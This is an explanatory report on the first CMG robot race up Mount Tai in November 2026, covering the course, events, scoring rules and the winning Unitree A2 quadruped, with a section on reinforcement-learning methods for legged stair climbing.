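# The November 2026 robot race up the steps of Mount Tai

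## The mountain, the organiser and the rules

The CMG World Robot Mount Tai Climbing Competition was a set of robot races on an old stone stairway in Tai'an, a city in Shandong province in eastern China. It was first held on Monday 2 November 2026, with nearly 90 teams from companies, universities and research institutes. Four-legged robots climbed 3.9 kilometres and more than 3,100 steps to Zhongtianmen, a gate partway up the mountain, and the winner's official time was 43 minutes 41 seconds. Humanoid robots had a much shorter course on the lower slopes, which the fastest finished in 27 minutes 26 seconds. Other four-legged machines carried goods such as eggs and watermelons, people climbed in powered exoskeletons, and wheeled and tracked machines had their own event. In *古老石阶邂逅前沿科技 首届世界机器人登泰山大赛举行*, a race-day report for the state news agency Xinhua, 滕 and 张 (2026) called it the first contest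 anywhere on a real mountain for embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot.

Two of the events were officially for "legged robots". In practice this meant quadrupeds, four-legged robots often called robot dogs, because humanoids, which have two legs and a roughly human shape, had a separate race. Stairs are easier for a quadruped. 虎嗅网's *机器人登泰山* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, points to the quadruped's extra feet on the ground and its lower centre of mass, the point at which a body's weight can be treated as acting. A body with a higher centre of mass tips more easily, so a humanoid needs much finer control of its balance.

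An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears to add force to their own movement. 人民網日本語版's *第1回世界ロボット泰山登山大会が開催 ロボットが5カテゴリーで対決* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, describes sensors that track how the wearer moves and pushes, so that the frame can detect whether the wearer is walking, climbing or standing still and adjust its assistance. The wearer still chooses the path and places their own feet, so a fast climb in an exoskeleton is not evidence that a robot could climb the same steps alone.

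### The organiser and the calendar

China Media Group (CMG) is China's state broadcasting group, formed in 2018 when the government merged the television network CCTV with the two national radio broadcasters. According to CCTV News's (央视新闻) *首届“CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛”启动* (2026), the competition's hosts were CMG's news and new-media centre, its Shandong bureau, its centre for sports and youth programmes, and the city government of Tai'an. CMG already ran a series of robot contests, and at the launch it presented the mountain as a "natural extreme testing ground" for machines leaving the laboratory. The city's reasons for hosting included the hope of attracting robotics projects to Tai'an, according to Global Times' *Inaugural CMG World Robot Mount Tai Competition enters qualifying phase* (2026).

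The same broadcaster organised the race, streamed it live and supplied much of the news about it. Xinhua, People's Daily and Global Times also belong to the state or the Communist Party, and the French agency AFP based its account on CCTV footage. These sources are good enough for routes, dates and official times, but weaker for judging how often robots failed or how much help they had. The state outlets did not hide the failures, though. Xinhua's *机器人，去泰山“修炼”了！* (2026) describes robots stumbling into the rock wall and many humanoids that still needed a human operator.

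CMG launched the competition on 28 July. At a press conference in Tai'an on 10 September, the organisers set the race for 29 October and promised practice sessions on the real stairway from mid-September, according to 央视新闻's *机器人即将挑战登泰山，就在下个月！* (2026). Teams could also train at the foot of the mountain, where a local company, Shandong CCRC Technology Group, had built a copy of the climb. Global Times describes 11 test tracks there, with narrow slippery steps, S-shaped flights and steps that robots have trouble detecting. Unlike the mountain, the site also had a hanging safety system.

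By late October the race had moved to 2 November. Global Times and the technology site 快科技, in *甩出人类几条街！机器狗登泰山竞速赛排位赛开赛* (2026), both gave the new date on 26 October, and neither explained the change. The qualifying round, held in the rain that same day, ranked the teams and doubled as a rehearsal for the support crews. Photographs in 新浪网's *山东泰安：首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛排位赛* (2026) show legged robots, some with wheels on their legs, setting off up wet stone steps. Wet steps are slippery, and the water reflects light, which makes it harder for a robot to detect where a step begins.

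### The course

Mount Tai is the highest mountain in Shandong. Chinese emperors made pilgrimages to it for hundreds of years, it is prominent in Chinese mythology, and it is now a UNESCO World Heritage site, according to CBS News' *Robots strut their stuff, race up sacred China mountain* (2026). The race used the lower part of the classic walkers' route, from Hongmen (the "Red Gate") at the foot to Zhongtianmen (the "Middle Gate of Heaven"). The shorter events finished along the way, at the temple of Doumugong and, further up, the pavilion of Hutiange.

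The day before the race, 央视新闻's *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛明日开赛* (2026) gave the full course as 3.9 kilometres, with more than 3,100 steps and 600 metres of ascent. Announcements had given the length as 4.5 kilometres in July and 3.8 in September. The number of steps hardly changed, so the differences probably come from how people measured the route and where they put the start line, rather than from a new route.

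These totals work out at an average gradient of about 15 per cent and a rise of just under 20 centimetres per step, which sounds like an ordinary staircase. The averages hide how unevenly the climb is spread. Subtracting the official figures for the shorter events from those for the whole course gives three stretches:

- Hongmen to Doumugong: 1.6 kilometres with a little over 600 steps, or about 400 steps per kilometre.
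- Doumugong to Hutiange: 1.7 kilometres with some 1,500 steps, or about 900 per kilometre.
- Hutiange to Zhongtianmen: only 600 metres, but with about 1,000 steps, or some 1,700 per kilometre.

The steps at the end of the full route are more than four times as densely packed as those at the beginning, and a robot that got that far reached them with warm motors and a partly empty battery. The steepest section, a run of bends called Shi'er Lianpan, rises 92 metres. Li Feng, a deputy director of the park's management committee, told Xinhua that one 2.6-kilometre stretch climbs about 400 metres.

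Flagstones, cobbles, ramps and tight bends interrupt the stairs, and the steps differ in height and depth. Some are barely deep enough for half an adult's foot, according to Xinhua's *On Mount Tai, a tough test for China's robots* (2026), and on the narrow ones a humanoid can sometimes land only the front of its foot. Centuries of walkers have worn the stone down, and there is loose gravel in places. A robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second, therefore cannot repeat the same step 3,100 times.

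None of the events reached the summit of Mount Tai, the Jade Emperor Peak, which stands at a little over 1,530 metres above sea level. The longest event ended at Zhongtianmen, at about 850 metres, nearly 700 metres below the summit. The load carriers stopped lower still, at Hutiange. No event used the Eighteen Bends, the steep stairway for which Mount Tai is best known, because it begins well above Zhongtianmen. Some reports wrongly said that the robots went to the top, including AFP's story, republished as *Robots race up China’s sacred Mount Tai carrying eggs and watermelons* (2026), which describes teams carrying goods "to the summit".

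Estimates of how long a person needs for the same climb vary. At the launch, CCTV News said walkers take two to three hours, while Zhang (2026), in *Robots tackle Mount Taishan in climbing competition, showcasing powerful capabilities*, put the usual time at an hour and a half to two hours. For a keen climber, CCTV News estimated nearly an hour the day before the race and 40 minutes the day after. The winning quadruped was far quicker than an ordinary visitor but slightly slower than the 40-minute climber, so any claim that robots outclimb people depends on which human time is used.

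### The events

CMG ran four official events and a demonstration event called the all-terrain challenge. The table gives the race-day routes. The figures for the optional humanoid stretch come from subtracting one official distance from another.

| Event | Route | Length | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped speed race | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen | 3.9 km | more than 3,100 |
| Quadruped load race | Hongmen to Hutiange | 3.3 km | more than 2,100 |
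| Humanoid speed race | Hongmen to Doumugong | 1.6 km | more than 600 |
| Optional humanoid stretch | Doumugong to Hutiange | about 1.7 km | about 1,500 |
| Exoskeleton event | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen | 3.9 km | more than 3,100 |
| All-terrain challenge | Hongmen to Zhongtianmen | 3.9 km | more than 3,100 |

The load race imitated the work of Mount Tai's porters, who carry supplies up the stairs on their shoulders. Robots had to load and unload at points along the way, and lost marks for damaged goods. According to 央视新闻's *3100级台阶极限竞速 五大“门派”机器人登泰山有多硬核* (2026), the organisers wanted to find out in the exoskeleton event whether the batteries would last and the frames would stay comfortable over a long climb. AFP reports cash prizes for the winners in several categories but gives no amounts in its passage on the fastest robots. The optional humanoid stretch had its own award.

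The all-terrain challenge was open to robots with wheels, tracks or both, spherical robots and other unusual designs. It was mainly a chance for makers to show how such designs cope with the ground, rather than a test of speed. A machine that can switch between wheels and tracks, for example, could scout a mountain path after an accident. The outcome of the challenge is unclear. 滕 and 张 name winners for the humanoid race and the two quadruped races but give no result for the challenge, and 人民網日本語版 names the same three winners. Xinhua's photographs show a tracked robot competing on the day, so at least one machine of this kind started.

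The humanoid race changed more than any other event in the last week. Under the September plan, humanoids would start at Wanxianlou, a gate tower a little above Hongmen, and climb 2.6 kilometres and more than 1,800 steps to Hutiange. Teams that got there could then try the final 600 metres to Zhongtianmen. 快科技 still gave the 2.6-kilometre course on 26 October. By 1 November the course had been shortened to 1.6 kilometres and just over 600 steps, ending at Doumugong.

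That is a two-thirds cut in the number of steps, and more of the old course was removed than this figure suggests, because the organisers also moved the start down to Hongmen for every event that did not already begin there, adding about 700 metres and 300 steps. The quadrupeds' courses grew by that amount, but the humanoids' course shrank because its finish moved a long way down the mountain. The stretch from Doumugong to Hutiange, compulsory in the old plan, became the optional extra, and the humanoid event no longer included the densest flight of steps.

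CCTV News published the new routes without explaining the change. The timing suggests that practice and the wet qualifying round persuaded the organisers that most humanoids would not reach Hutiange, but that is a guess. The humanoids raced on the gentlest part of the stairway, so their times cannot be compared with those of the quadrupeds.

### Scoring and penalties

The quadrupeds started two minutes apart, so they did not reach the top in order of their times. Reporters from a Hubei newspaper saw later starters overtake earlier ones and operators jog to keep up, according to 极目新闻's *世界机器人登泰山大赛* (2026).

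In the quadruped speed race, the organisers multiplied each robot's time by a weight that was lower for more autonomous robots, so the shortest time did not necessarily win. An autonomous robot moves and chooses its path without a person steering, whereas a person steers a remote-controlled robot even if it keeps its own balance and places its own feet. To take invented numbers, if full autonomy had a weight of 1 and remote control a weight of 1.2, a remote-controlled robot that climbed in 40 minutes would score 48 and lose to an autonomous one that took 45. CCTV News (央视新闻) and Huxiu (虎嗅网) explain the rule but don't give the real weights, which would show how much the organisers valued autonomy. CCTV News describes the weighting only for this event, so it is unclear whether a humanoid gained anything by climbing without remote control.

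According to 杨 (2026), in *首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛收官，宇树科技斩获1金2银*, the winning robot ran fully autonomously, climbed in 41 minutes 41 seconds and received two minutes of penalties, for a final result of 43:41. This is the sum of the climbing time and the penalties, with no discount for autonomy. Either full autonomy carried a weight of exactly 1 and less autonomous robots had their times increased, or the published times leave out the weighting. In the second case, the times alone would not be enough to reconstruct the ranking.

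The competition rules barred teams from giving their robots any manual assistance during a run, according to *機械人登泰山大賽臨時改設固定檢查點 裁判體能不支促賽制調整* (2026), from the Chinese-language daily Sing Tao (星島日報). A robot that ran off the course out of control or endangered visitors would get a time penalty based on how serious the incident was. 虎嗅網 instead describes set penalties of 50 or 100 seconds for helping a robot by hand, carrying it, or letting it leave the course. Under those penalties, a team whose robot has fallen may do better to pick it up and lose the time than to wait for it to recover by itself.

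No combination of 50- and 100-second penalties adds up to the winner's 120 seconds, so either the list is missing a penalty or one of the published figures is wrong. Battery changes seem to have been allowed, since the chief referee, Su Qingwei, said that a robot can swap its battery and speed up again.

Su had a practical reason to compare the two. The organisers originally planned to have a referee follow each robot up the whole course, but in the qualifying round many referees were slower than the robots. The organisers switched to fixed posts, with a referee every 50 to 60 metres and extra ones at blind bends and on the higher sections. Each referee noted how a robot passed and walked with it for a short distance. That means about 65 to 80 posts on the full course. No referee now saw a whole run, so a robot's total penalties depended on dozens of people noticing and recording the same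 kinds of help in the same way.

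## How a legged robot climbs steps: the ANYmal mountain hike and later work

The teams at Mount Tai appear to have published little about the controllers that moved their robots' legs, but researchers elsewhere have described the general technique in detail. One of the clearest accounts is *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which explains how ANYmal, a quadruped at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, hiked a mountain trail in about the time a person needs. The fastest robots at Mount Tai were much quicker than ANYmal, but recent stair-climbing research still uses many of the same methods.

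### The hike on the Etzel

The route was a 2.2-kilometre loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 metres of ascent and slopes of up to 38 per cent. It included high steps and wet rock, and the descent crossed slippery ground and tree roots in a forest. ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the walking time on the official signpost. It finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 minutes in a hiking planner that rates the route as difficult.

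The robot never fell. It stopped only for people to reattach a shoe and swap the batteries. The repair would count as an intervention in a race, even though nobody helped the robot walk. One hike is too few to estimate a failure rate, but Miki and colleagues also report no falls in snow, in forests or underground. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest, four ANYmals with the same controller covered more than 1,700 metres without falling.

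ANYmal's controller takes a velocity command that sets how fast to move forwards and sideways and how fast to turn. It works out the leg movements but not the route. The account of the hike leaves out who or what gave the commands, so the hike is good evidence about balance and footing but weak evidence about finding the way.

Mount Tai's full course has five times as much ascent as ANYmal's loop. The winning quadruped averaged about 1.5 metres per second, going by its official time, compared with roughly 0.5 for ANYmal.

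### Learning to walk in simulation

In an older approach, a program uses a map of the ground to choose each foothold, the spot where a foot will land, and then calculates a movement that puts the foot there. This works well when the map is right, but outdoors it often isn't. Grass looks solid to a depth sensor, snow may not show up at all, and a reflective floor in one of the ETH tests appeared in the map as a trench. The wet stone in the qualifying round at Mount Tai could cause similar errors.

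Miki and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The program here is a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for the legs. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. ANYmal's policy acted 50 times a second with γ at 0.996, so a reward five seconds away counted for a little over a third of an immediate one. The training therefore covers the next few stairs, but not how to pace a long climb.

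Most of the reward came from obeying the velocity command. The robot earned the full amount if it moved in the right direction at least as fast as commanded. Otherwise the reward shrank as exp(−d²), where d measures the shortfall. The researchers subtracted points for bouncing or rocking the body, jerky joints, high torque (the turning force of the motors), sliding feet and knocks to the shins or knees. They also subtracted points for lifting a foot more than 20 centimetres above everything around it. A run ended early if the body hit the ground or tilted too far, or if a motor exceeded its torque limit. The policy had to learn how to climb stairs by trial and error, since none of these rules describes how to do it.

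A real robot would break long before it had made enough mistakes to learn from, so the training took place in a simulator with 1,000 copies of ANYmal walking at once. The simulator randomly varied the weight of the body and legs and the starting posture and speed. It also pushed the robots and sometimes made their feet slippery, so a policy that worked only for one exact weight or level of friction would score badly.

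The simulated ground got harder as the policy improved. It included slopes, blocks and four types of stairs, with steps from 1 to 22 centimetres high and from 25 centimetres to a metre deep. In one type, the height and depth varied at random from step to step, as they do on Mount Tai. But some treads on Mount Tai are much shallower than 25 centimetres, so a controller with exactly this training would not have been trained on them.

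Moving a policy from the simulator to a real machine is called simulation-to-reality transfer, and it often fails because the policy has learned something that is only true in the simulator. When the ETH team's simulator stored the ground as a grid of heights, the fronts of the steps came out slightly sloped instead of vertical. The policy exploited those slopes and transferred badly to the real robot. The researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs out of boxes and put the final policy on ANYmal without further training.

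### Teacher and student

A simulator holds the exact height of the ground, the friction under each foot and the force of every push, but a robot on a mountain has none of this information. Miki and colleagues therefore trained two policies. A "teacher" received the exact information and learned to walk by reinforcement learning. A "student" then learned to copy the teacher from the kind of data the real robot would have.

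Some of the student's data came from the robot's own body, which engineers call proprioception: joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and motion, and the last few commands to the joints. The rest came from a map of the surrounding ground, with deliberate errors. In 60 per cent of the training runs the map had ordinary errors, and in 30 per cent it was badly offset, as if the robot had misjudged its own position or stood on soft ground. In the remaining 10 per cent the map was too noisy to be of any use.

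The student learned to match the teacher's commands and to reconstruct its surroundings, with errors in the reconstruction counting half as much as errors in the commands. It therefore had to work out things it couldn't measure directly, such as whether the ground was slippery.

To do this it kept a running estimate of its situation, which the paper calls a belief state. A network with a memory combined the body readings, the map and earlier estimates into a provisional belief. From this it calculated a set of weights α between 0 and 1, and then

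final belief = processed provisional belief + α × map features

A weight near 1 lets that part of the map through, and a weight near 0 blocks it. When the map conflicts with what the legs are doing, the weights can fall, and the robot then walks mainly by proprioception without switching to a separate emergency mode.

In simulation on standard stairs, the weights brought the student's commands only about 11 per cent closer to the teacher's when the map was good, and about 4 per cent closer when it was bad. The memory mattered more, because networks without a memory failed to reconstruct the hidden information at all.

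The researchers tested the fallback by covering ANYmal's sensors and sending it up and down two steps. When a front foot hit the first step, the robot's estimate of the ground changed, and it then climbed the steps. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

The same team also measured how much the map helped. They had the robot try single wooden steps of different heights, ten times each. An earlier controller without a map began to fail often at 20 centimetres, which is close to the average step on Mount Tai. The new controller reliably managed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres and walked at 1.2 metres per second, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. A robot can use proprioception to recover when its map is wrong, but it will be slow if it has to find each stair by bumping into it.

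ANYmal's body-mounted sensors were a weakness for climbing a steep stairway. When the robot walks uphill, the ground behind each edge is hidden from them, and the policy treats the surface as if it continues. According to the paper, the robot might step off a narrow ledge or stepping stone and fall.

### One step, from scan to foot contact

The policy doesn't drive the motors directly. It chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple formula turns the target into torque. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, give the formula for a humanoid:

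torque = kp × (target angle − angle) − kd × (angular speed)

- **Torque** is the turning force that the motor applies, in newton-metres.
- **Target angle** is the joint angle that the policy has asked for.
- **Angle** is the joint's current angle, measured by a sensor.
- **Angular speed** is how fast the joint is turning.
- **kp** is the stiffness, a fixed number that sets how hard the motor pulls for each unit of distance from the target.
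- **kd** is the damping, a fixed number that sets how strongly the motor resists fast movement.

The joint behaves like a spring with a brake. In an invented example, kp is 100, kd is 2, and a knee is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target while turning towards it at 3 radians per second. The spring term gives 20 newton-metres of torque and the brake subtracts 6, leaving 14.

The formula also determines how hard a foot pushes. A foot on solid stone can't reach a target below the surface, so the joint never reaches its target angle and the motor keeps pushing. A policy can press harder by setting the target deeper.

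Now suppose that ANYmal approaches a 20-centimetre step at 1.2 metres per second. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The robot scans the ground with depth cameras or with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software estimates the robot's position and combines the scans into an elevation map, a grid with one height for each spot. It updates the map 20 times a second, or every 6 centimetres of travel.
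2. The policy reads 52 heights around each foot, in circles that reach out to 48 centimetres. The points ahead of a front foot now show ground 20 centimetres higher.
3. The policy combines these heights with the body readings. It then adjusts a standard stepping motion by changing the timing of each leg and shifting the targets of the 12 joints. It does this every 2.4 centimetres of travel.
4. The motors follow the targets, the front foot rises above the edge before touching it, and the body leans forward to make room for the hind legs.
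5. The foot comes down and meets the stone. The joints stop short of their targets, and the policy can detect this because its input includes recent targets as well as recent angles.
6. If the map was wrong and the foot hits the front of the step instead, the belief about the ground changes and the leg lifts higher on the next attempt.

The student gets no force-sensor readings from the feet. Contact forces were among the data that only the teacher received, so the student has to infer contact from how its joints and body move.

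### Stairs and trails since 2025

Quadrupeds have become much faster since the Etzel hike. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes KAIST HOUND, a Korean robot that covered 1.1 kilometres of a campus with stairs and ramps and 340 metres of a forest trail with logs and roots. It too learned from a teacher with exact information about the ground. Its controller switches between a trot, which moves diagonal pairs of legs together, and a bound, in which the front legs and the hind legs take turns. The trot was steadier and used less energy, while the bound was better at high speed and on high steps. In simulation, a controller that chose its own gait came within 5 per cent of the best result on average, compared with 13 per cent for one that could only bound and 25 per cent for one that could only trot.

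HOUND reached its top speed of 6 metres per second only for an instant, while jumping down three steps. Kang and colleagues describe a completed run on each outdoor route but give no success rate for those routes. Impacts of more than ten times the force of gravity corrupted the lidar's measurements and sometimes shut it down, until the team mounted it on a 3D-printed shock absorber. Running up thousands of stone steps will also shake a robot dog's sensors, so even the fastest controller isn't much use unless the lidar can withstand the impacts.

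Humanoids have less room for error because they stand on one foot for part of every stride. Zhu and colleagues worked on where that foot lands. Reinforcement learning tends to produce short, low-effort steps that end on the nearest edge of a stair. Simulators tolerate this, but on a real stair the foot can slip off. The researchers filled each simulated foot with invisible points and subtracted reward whenever a point entered the zone around an edge, and more if the foot was moving fast. They then tested policies with and without this penalty on a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid:

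| Terrain | Simulation, with penalty | Simulation, without | Real robot, with penalty | Real robot, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up stairs | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Down stairs | 99.95% | 99.82% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 100% | 99.94% | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two policies performed almost equally in simulation but differed on the real stairs. With only ten tries, the difference between 10 and 8 could easily be luck, but all three results point the same way. This is a strong argument for testing on real steps. It also suggests why Mount Tai was so hard for humanoids. If a tread is shallower than the robot's foot, the robot can't keep its whole foot away from the edge.

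In these tests, a person gave the G1 speed commands by remote control, so the robot did not choose its own path. It also had to stand still before switching from its stair policy to its running policy. In the longest test, it walked over several staircases for four minutes without falling or being helped, while the winning humanoid at Mount Tai needed more than 27 minutes.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FastStair*, wanted speed as well as safe footing. They brought back the older idea of a program that plans each foothold, but used it only during training. Their planner relies on a quantity that predicts where a walking body is falling:

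ξ = x + v/ω, with ω = √(g/z)

Here x is the forward position of the centre of mass, v its forward speed, z its height above the ground and g the acceleration due to gravity. To come to a stop, the robot would have to put its foot roughly at ξ. If the centre of mass is one metre up and moving at 1.5 metres per second, ξ is nearly half a metre ahead of it, which is farther than the depth of an ordinary stair.

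The planner scores possible footholds near the expected landing point by how well they suit the robot's stride and balance and how flat the ground is, then picks the best. The policy then receives a reward of exp(−10 × distance), where distance is how far the foot is from the planned path in metres. A 5-centimetre miss gets about 61 per cent of the full reward and a 20-centimetre miss about 14 per cent. This made the policy safe but poor at keeping to the commanded speed, so the team trained separate versions for low and high speeds and merged them into one network.

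The resulting policy ran on Oli, a humanoid 1.65 metres tall that weighs 55 kilograms. Oli climbed 33 steps at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou in 12 seconds and won a robot stair race there. At high speed it climbed two steps per stride. In simulation on 25-centimetre steps, more than 70 per cent of the robots crossed the stairs when commanded to move at 2 metres per second, faster than any speed in their training. A rival policy trained on recordings of human movement tended to stall at the foot of the stairs at commanded speeds above 1 metre per second. Liu and colleagues do not report how many attempts failed on the real robot, and the Canton Tower steps were all the same height.

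Longer mixed courses are harder. In *RPL* (2026), a Unitree G1 went back and forth over a 50-metre course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones, and one misstep anywhere ended the attempt. It completed three of five runs with empty hands and three of five with a 2-kilogram load. The two failures without a load happened on the stones and on the stairs.

*STEP* (2026), from November, reports much better results on separate obstacles. A Noetix E1 humanoid completed 98 of 100 indoor trials without human help, including all 20 on stairs with 20-centimetre steps. Both failures were at a 70-centimetre gap. The robot also went up and down 15-centimetre stairs backwards in all 20 attempts, although its camera couldn't see the steps behind it.

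Even a perfect score of this kind is weak evidence that a robot could climb a mountain, because twenty successes in twenty attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in seven. If every step carried the same independent risk, a robot could fail on no more than about one step in 870 to have an even chance of climbing 600 without a fall. For 3,100 steps, the limit is about one in 4,500. The closest outdoor comparison is probably the Tiangong humanoid, which used vision-based walking to climb 134 steps to the top of a park in Beijing, according to CGTN's *Chinese humanoid robot conquers steep outdoor staircase to show off increased mobility*. That is less than a quarter of the steps in the humanoid race at Mount Tai.

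### What the Mount Tai teams described

The day before the race, CCTV News described mapping as the basic skill for both quadrupeds and humanoids. The robot scans the mountain path with an infrared laser and builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of measured points that shows the steps, slopes and obstacles. UNIUBI, a Hangzhou company, told Zhang that its quadruped used lidar in this way to tell steps from rocks and to navigate. The practice sessions planned from mid-September would have given teams time to map the stairway. No source shows how many teams did so, or how much their robots relied on a stored map during the race.

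A stored map is useful only if the robot can locate itself on it accurately. *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), a study of a quadruped called Raibo, reports that errors in the robot's estimate of its own position made it nearly impossible to control. The researchers gave it a ready-made height map and tracked it with external motion-capture cameras, which a team can't install along a mountain. On a stairway, an error of 30 centimetres can put a foot on the wrong step. The Mount Tai robots therefore probably used stored maps mainly for the route and live sensing for their feet, but this is an inference from the research, and the teams haven't documented it.

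The robots' live sensing included cameras, which many humanoid teams had moved from the head to the chest. CCTV News also reported that the robots sensed force through their joints when a foot touched the ground, and used it to adjust their stride length and stay balanced. This is consistent with the control formula, in which a joint under load stays short of its target. But older controllers can measure joint forces too, so the report doesn't prove that the teams used reinforcement learning or teacher-student training.

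The teams were more open about their adjustments on the mountain. A student from Shandong University told CCTV News that new software had raised the robot's speed on flat ground from about 0.8 to 1.1 metres per second. The team planned to try it on site and go back to the previous day's version if it didn't work. During the race, the same robot needed two attempts at a steep place only 18 or 19 centimetres wide at its narrowest, but didn't fall. Beijing Lingyi Technology, which won the quadruped race, had changed its software to make its robots walk with their bodies lower than usual. Another team had practised on mountains around Shenzhen and still found Mount Tai harder.

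Zhang Guoteng, a professor at Shandong University, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨机器人“登泰山”，产业如何再登高？* (2026) that his team ran into problems it had not met in the laboratory. Screws in a humanoid's foot snapped on the stairs, and the terrain and temperature drained the batteries faster than expected. The team also brought back measurements of joint torque, body posture and energy use, which could make a simulator more realistic, although a better walking policy alone would not stop a screw from breaking.

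According to Xinhua, Wang Yingtong of UNIUBI divided the robot's abilities into a "brain", which recognises the surroundings and plans the path, and a "cerebellum", which coordinates the joints. The research makes a similar division, with a velocity command linking the two parts. Either a navigation program or a person with a remote control can send that command to the same walking controller, so an observer can't tell from a robot's gait on the stairs which of them is steering.

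## The quadruped speed race

Beijing Lingyi Technology won the quadruped speed race in an official time of 43 minutes 41 seconds, using an A2 robot made by the Hangzhou company Unitree. Beijing Lingyi is a wholly owned subsidiary of Unitree, according to Unitree's share prospectus (2026).

The robots started two minutes apart, so a fast one could catch the robot ahead early in the climb. A robot on course for a one-hour finish that started two minutes before the winning A2 would be 130 metres ahead when the A2 set off. At its average speed, the A2 would catch it about four and a half minutes later, with nearly 3.5 kilometres to go.

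The operators had more trouble than the fast robots. According to 极目新闻, they had to jog and could barely keep up. A photograph in 凤凰网山东's *机器人登泰山很能打，也很费“后勤”* (2026) shows a technician running up the stone path while steering a quadruped. Xinhua reported that the competition's most popular scene was robot dogs trotting uphill, chased by worn-out engineers. Wang Jian, an engineer with a Shenzhen team that entered all the quadruped events, told CCTV News that his colleagues took turns on the mountain because one person would get too tired.

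The quadrupeds' failure rate is unknown. Xinhua doesn't say which event the robots that hit the rock wall were in or how often robots hit it, and none of the race reports gives the number of quadrupeds that started or finished. 凤凰网山东 also photographed a team replacing worn foot parts on the course.

### The A2 and its lower stance

Unitree launched the A2 in August 2025 for industrial work. It weighed about 37 kilograms at the time, according to TechNode's *Unitree debuts A2 robot dog with 20km range and 100kg load capacity* (2025), but the company's current product page lists about 42 kilograms. The table compares Unitree's figures with the conditions at Mount Tai.

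| Feature | Unitree's figure | At Mount Tai |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with batteries | about 42 kg | carried up 600 m |
| Joints | 12, with up to about 180 newton-metres of torque | |
| Highest stair | 30 cm | just under 20 cm on average |
| Steepest slope | about 45 degrees | about 9 degrees on average, much steeper on the stairs |
| Speed | up to 3.7 m/s, briefly about 5 | about 1.5 m/s on average |
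| Walking time without a load | more than 5 hours, or about 20 km | under 45 minutes |
| Battery capacity | 907 watt-hours in two batteries | |

These are Unitree's own figures, and the company warns that they vary with configuration and setting. The standard A2 has one lidar and a camera, while a "Pro" version has a second lidar. The race reports don't specify which version won. 快科技's *43分41秒登顶！首届CMG世界机器人登泰山大赛足式竞速冠军出炉* (2026) mentions a depth camera, which Unitree doesn't list, so the team may have added one.

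The 30-centimetre stair limit is almost the same as the height ANYmal managed reliably in the ETH tests of 2022. But the A2 climbed nearly four times as fast as ANYmal, which gained 120 metres in 31 minutes on the Etzel, or about 0.06 metres per second. The A2's ascent was also much longer.

Energy was probably not the limit for a robot without a load. Lifting 42 kilograms by 600 metres takes

42 × 9.81 × 600 ≈ 247,000 joules ≈ 69 watt-hours,

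which is less than 8 per cent of the battery capacity. Ordinary walking for the same length of time would use up to another 126 watt-hours, going by Unitree's five-hour figure. The real total must have been higher, because motors waste energy as heat and fast climbing is harder than walking on the flat. But even three times this estimate would fit in one charge. The A2 can also swap one battery while running on the other, though no report mentions whether the team did this.

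The team's main known change was the lower walking posture, which its leader, Chen Xiyun, told CCTV News was meant for steep ground. The reason is simple geometry. A robot standing still on a slope tips backwards once its centre of mass is no longer above the area between its feet. If the centre of mass is midway between the front and hind feet, this happens at an angle θ given by

tan θ = (half the distance between front and hind feet) ÷ (height of the centre of mass)

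Suppose, for illustration, that a robot's front and back feet are 60 centimetres apart. With its centre of mass 45 centimetres above the ground, it tips over on a slope of about 34 degrees. If it crouches to lower its centre of mass to 35 centimetres, it stays up until about 41 degrees. A stairway with steps 20 centimetres high and 25 centimetres deep slopes at about 39 degrees, so the robot would need to crouch or lean forward to stand on it.

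Crouching puts the knee further out from the foot, so the motor has to supply more torque to hold the same weight. If two legs share the A2's weight, each carries about 206 newtons. A knee 10 centimetres to the side of the line of force then needs about 21 newton-metres, and at 20 centimetres it needs about 41. Both are far below the A2's limit, but the heat in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque produces roughly four times the heat. Chen's team evidently thought the extra stability justified the extra heat for a climb of less than an hour.

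### How fast it climbed

The official time of 43:41 is 2,621 seconds. Without the two-minute penalty that 杨 reported, it is 2,501 seconds. The official course figures then give these averages:

| | With penalty (43:41) | Climbing only (41:41) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per second | 1.49 m | 1.56 m |
| Height gained per second | 0.23 m | 0.24 m |
| Stone steps per second | 1.18 | 1.24 |

The second column better measures how fast the robot moved, but the two columns differ by less than 5 per cent. Neither gives the speed on the stairs. If the average step were 35 centimetres deep, the 3,100 steps would cover only about 1.1 kilometres, and the other 2.8 kilometres would be landings, ramps and paving. A robot that ran those parts at 2 metres per second would have to climb nearly three steps per second to finish in 41:41. If it ran them at 3 metres per second, two steps per second would be enough.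 The organisers would need to publish split times to show which estimate is closer.

Zhou Tong, a deputy general manager at the Shandong robot maker Yobotics, told Xinhua that 3 metres per second may seem sufficient in a laboratory, but competition pushes developers to try for 6 or even 7. The winner's average on the mountain was about a quarter of that, so top speed is a poor guide to how long a robot will take on a course like this one.

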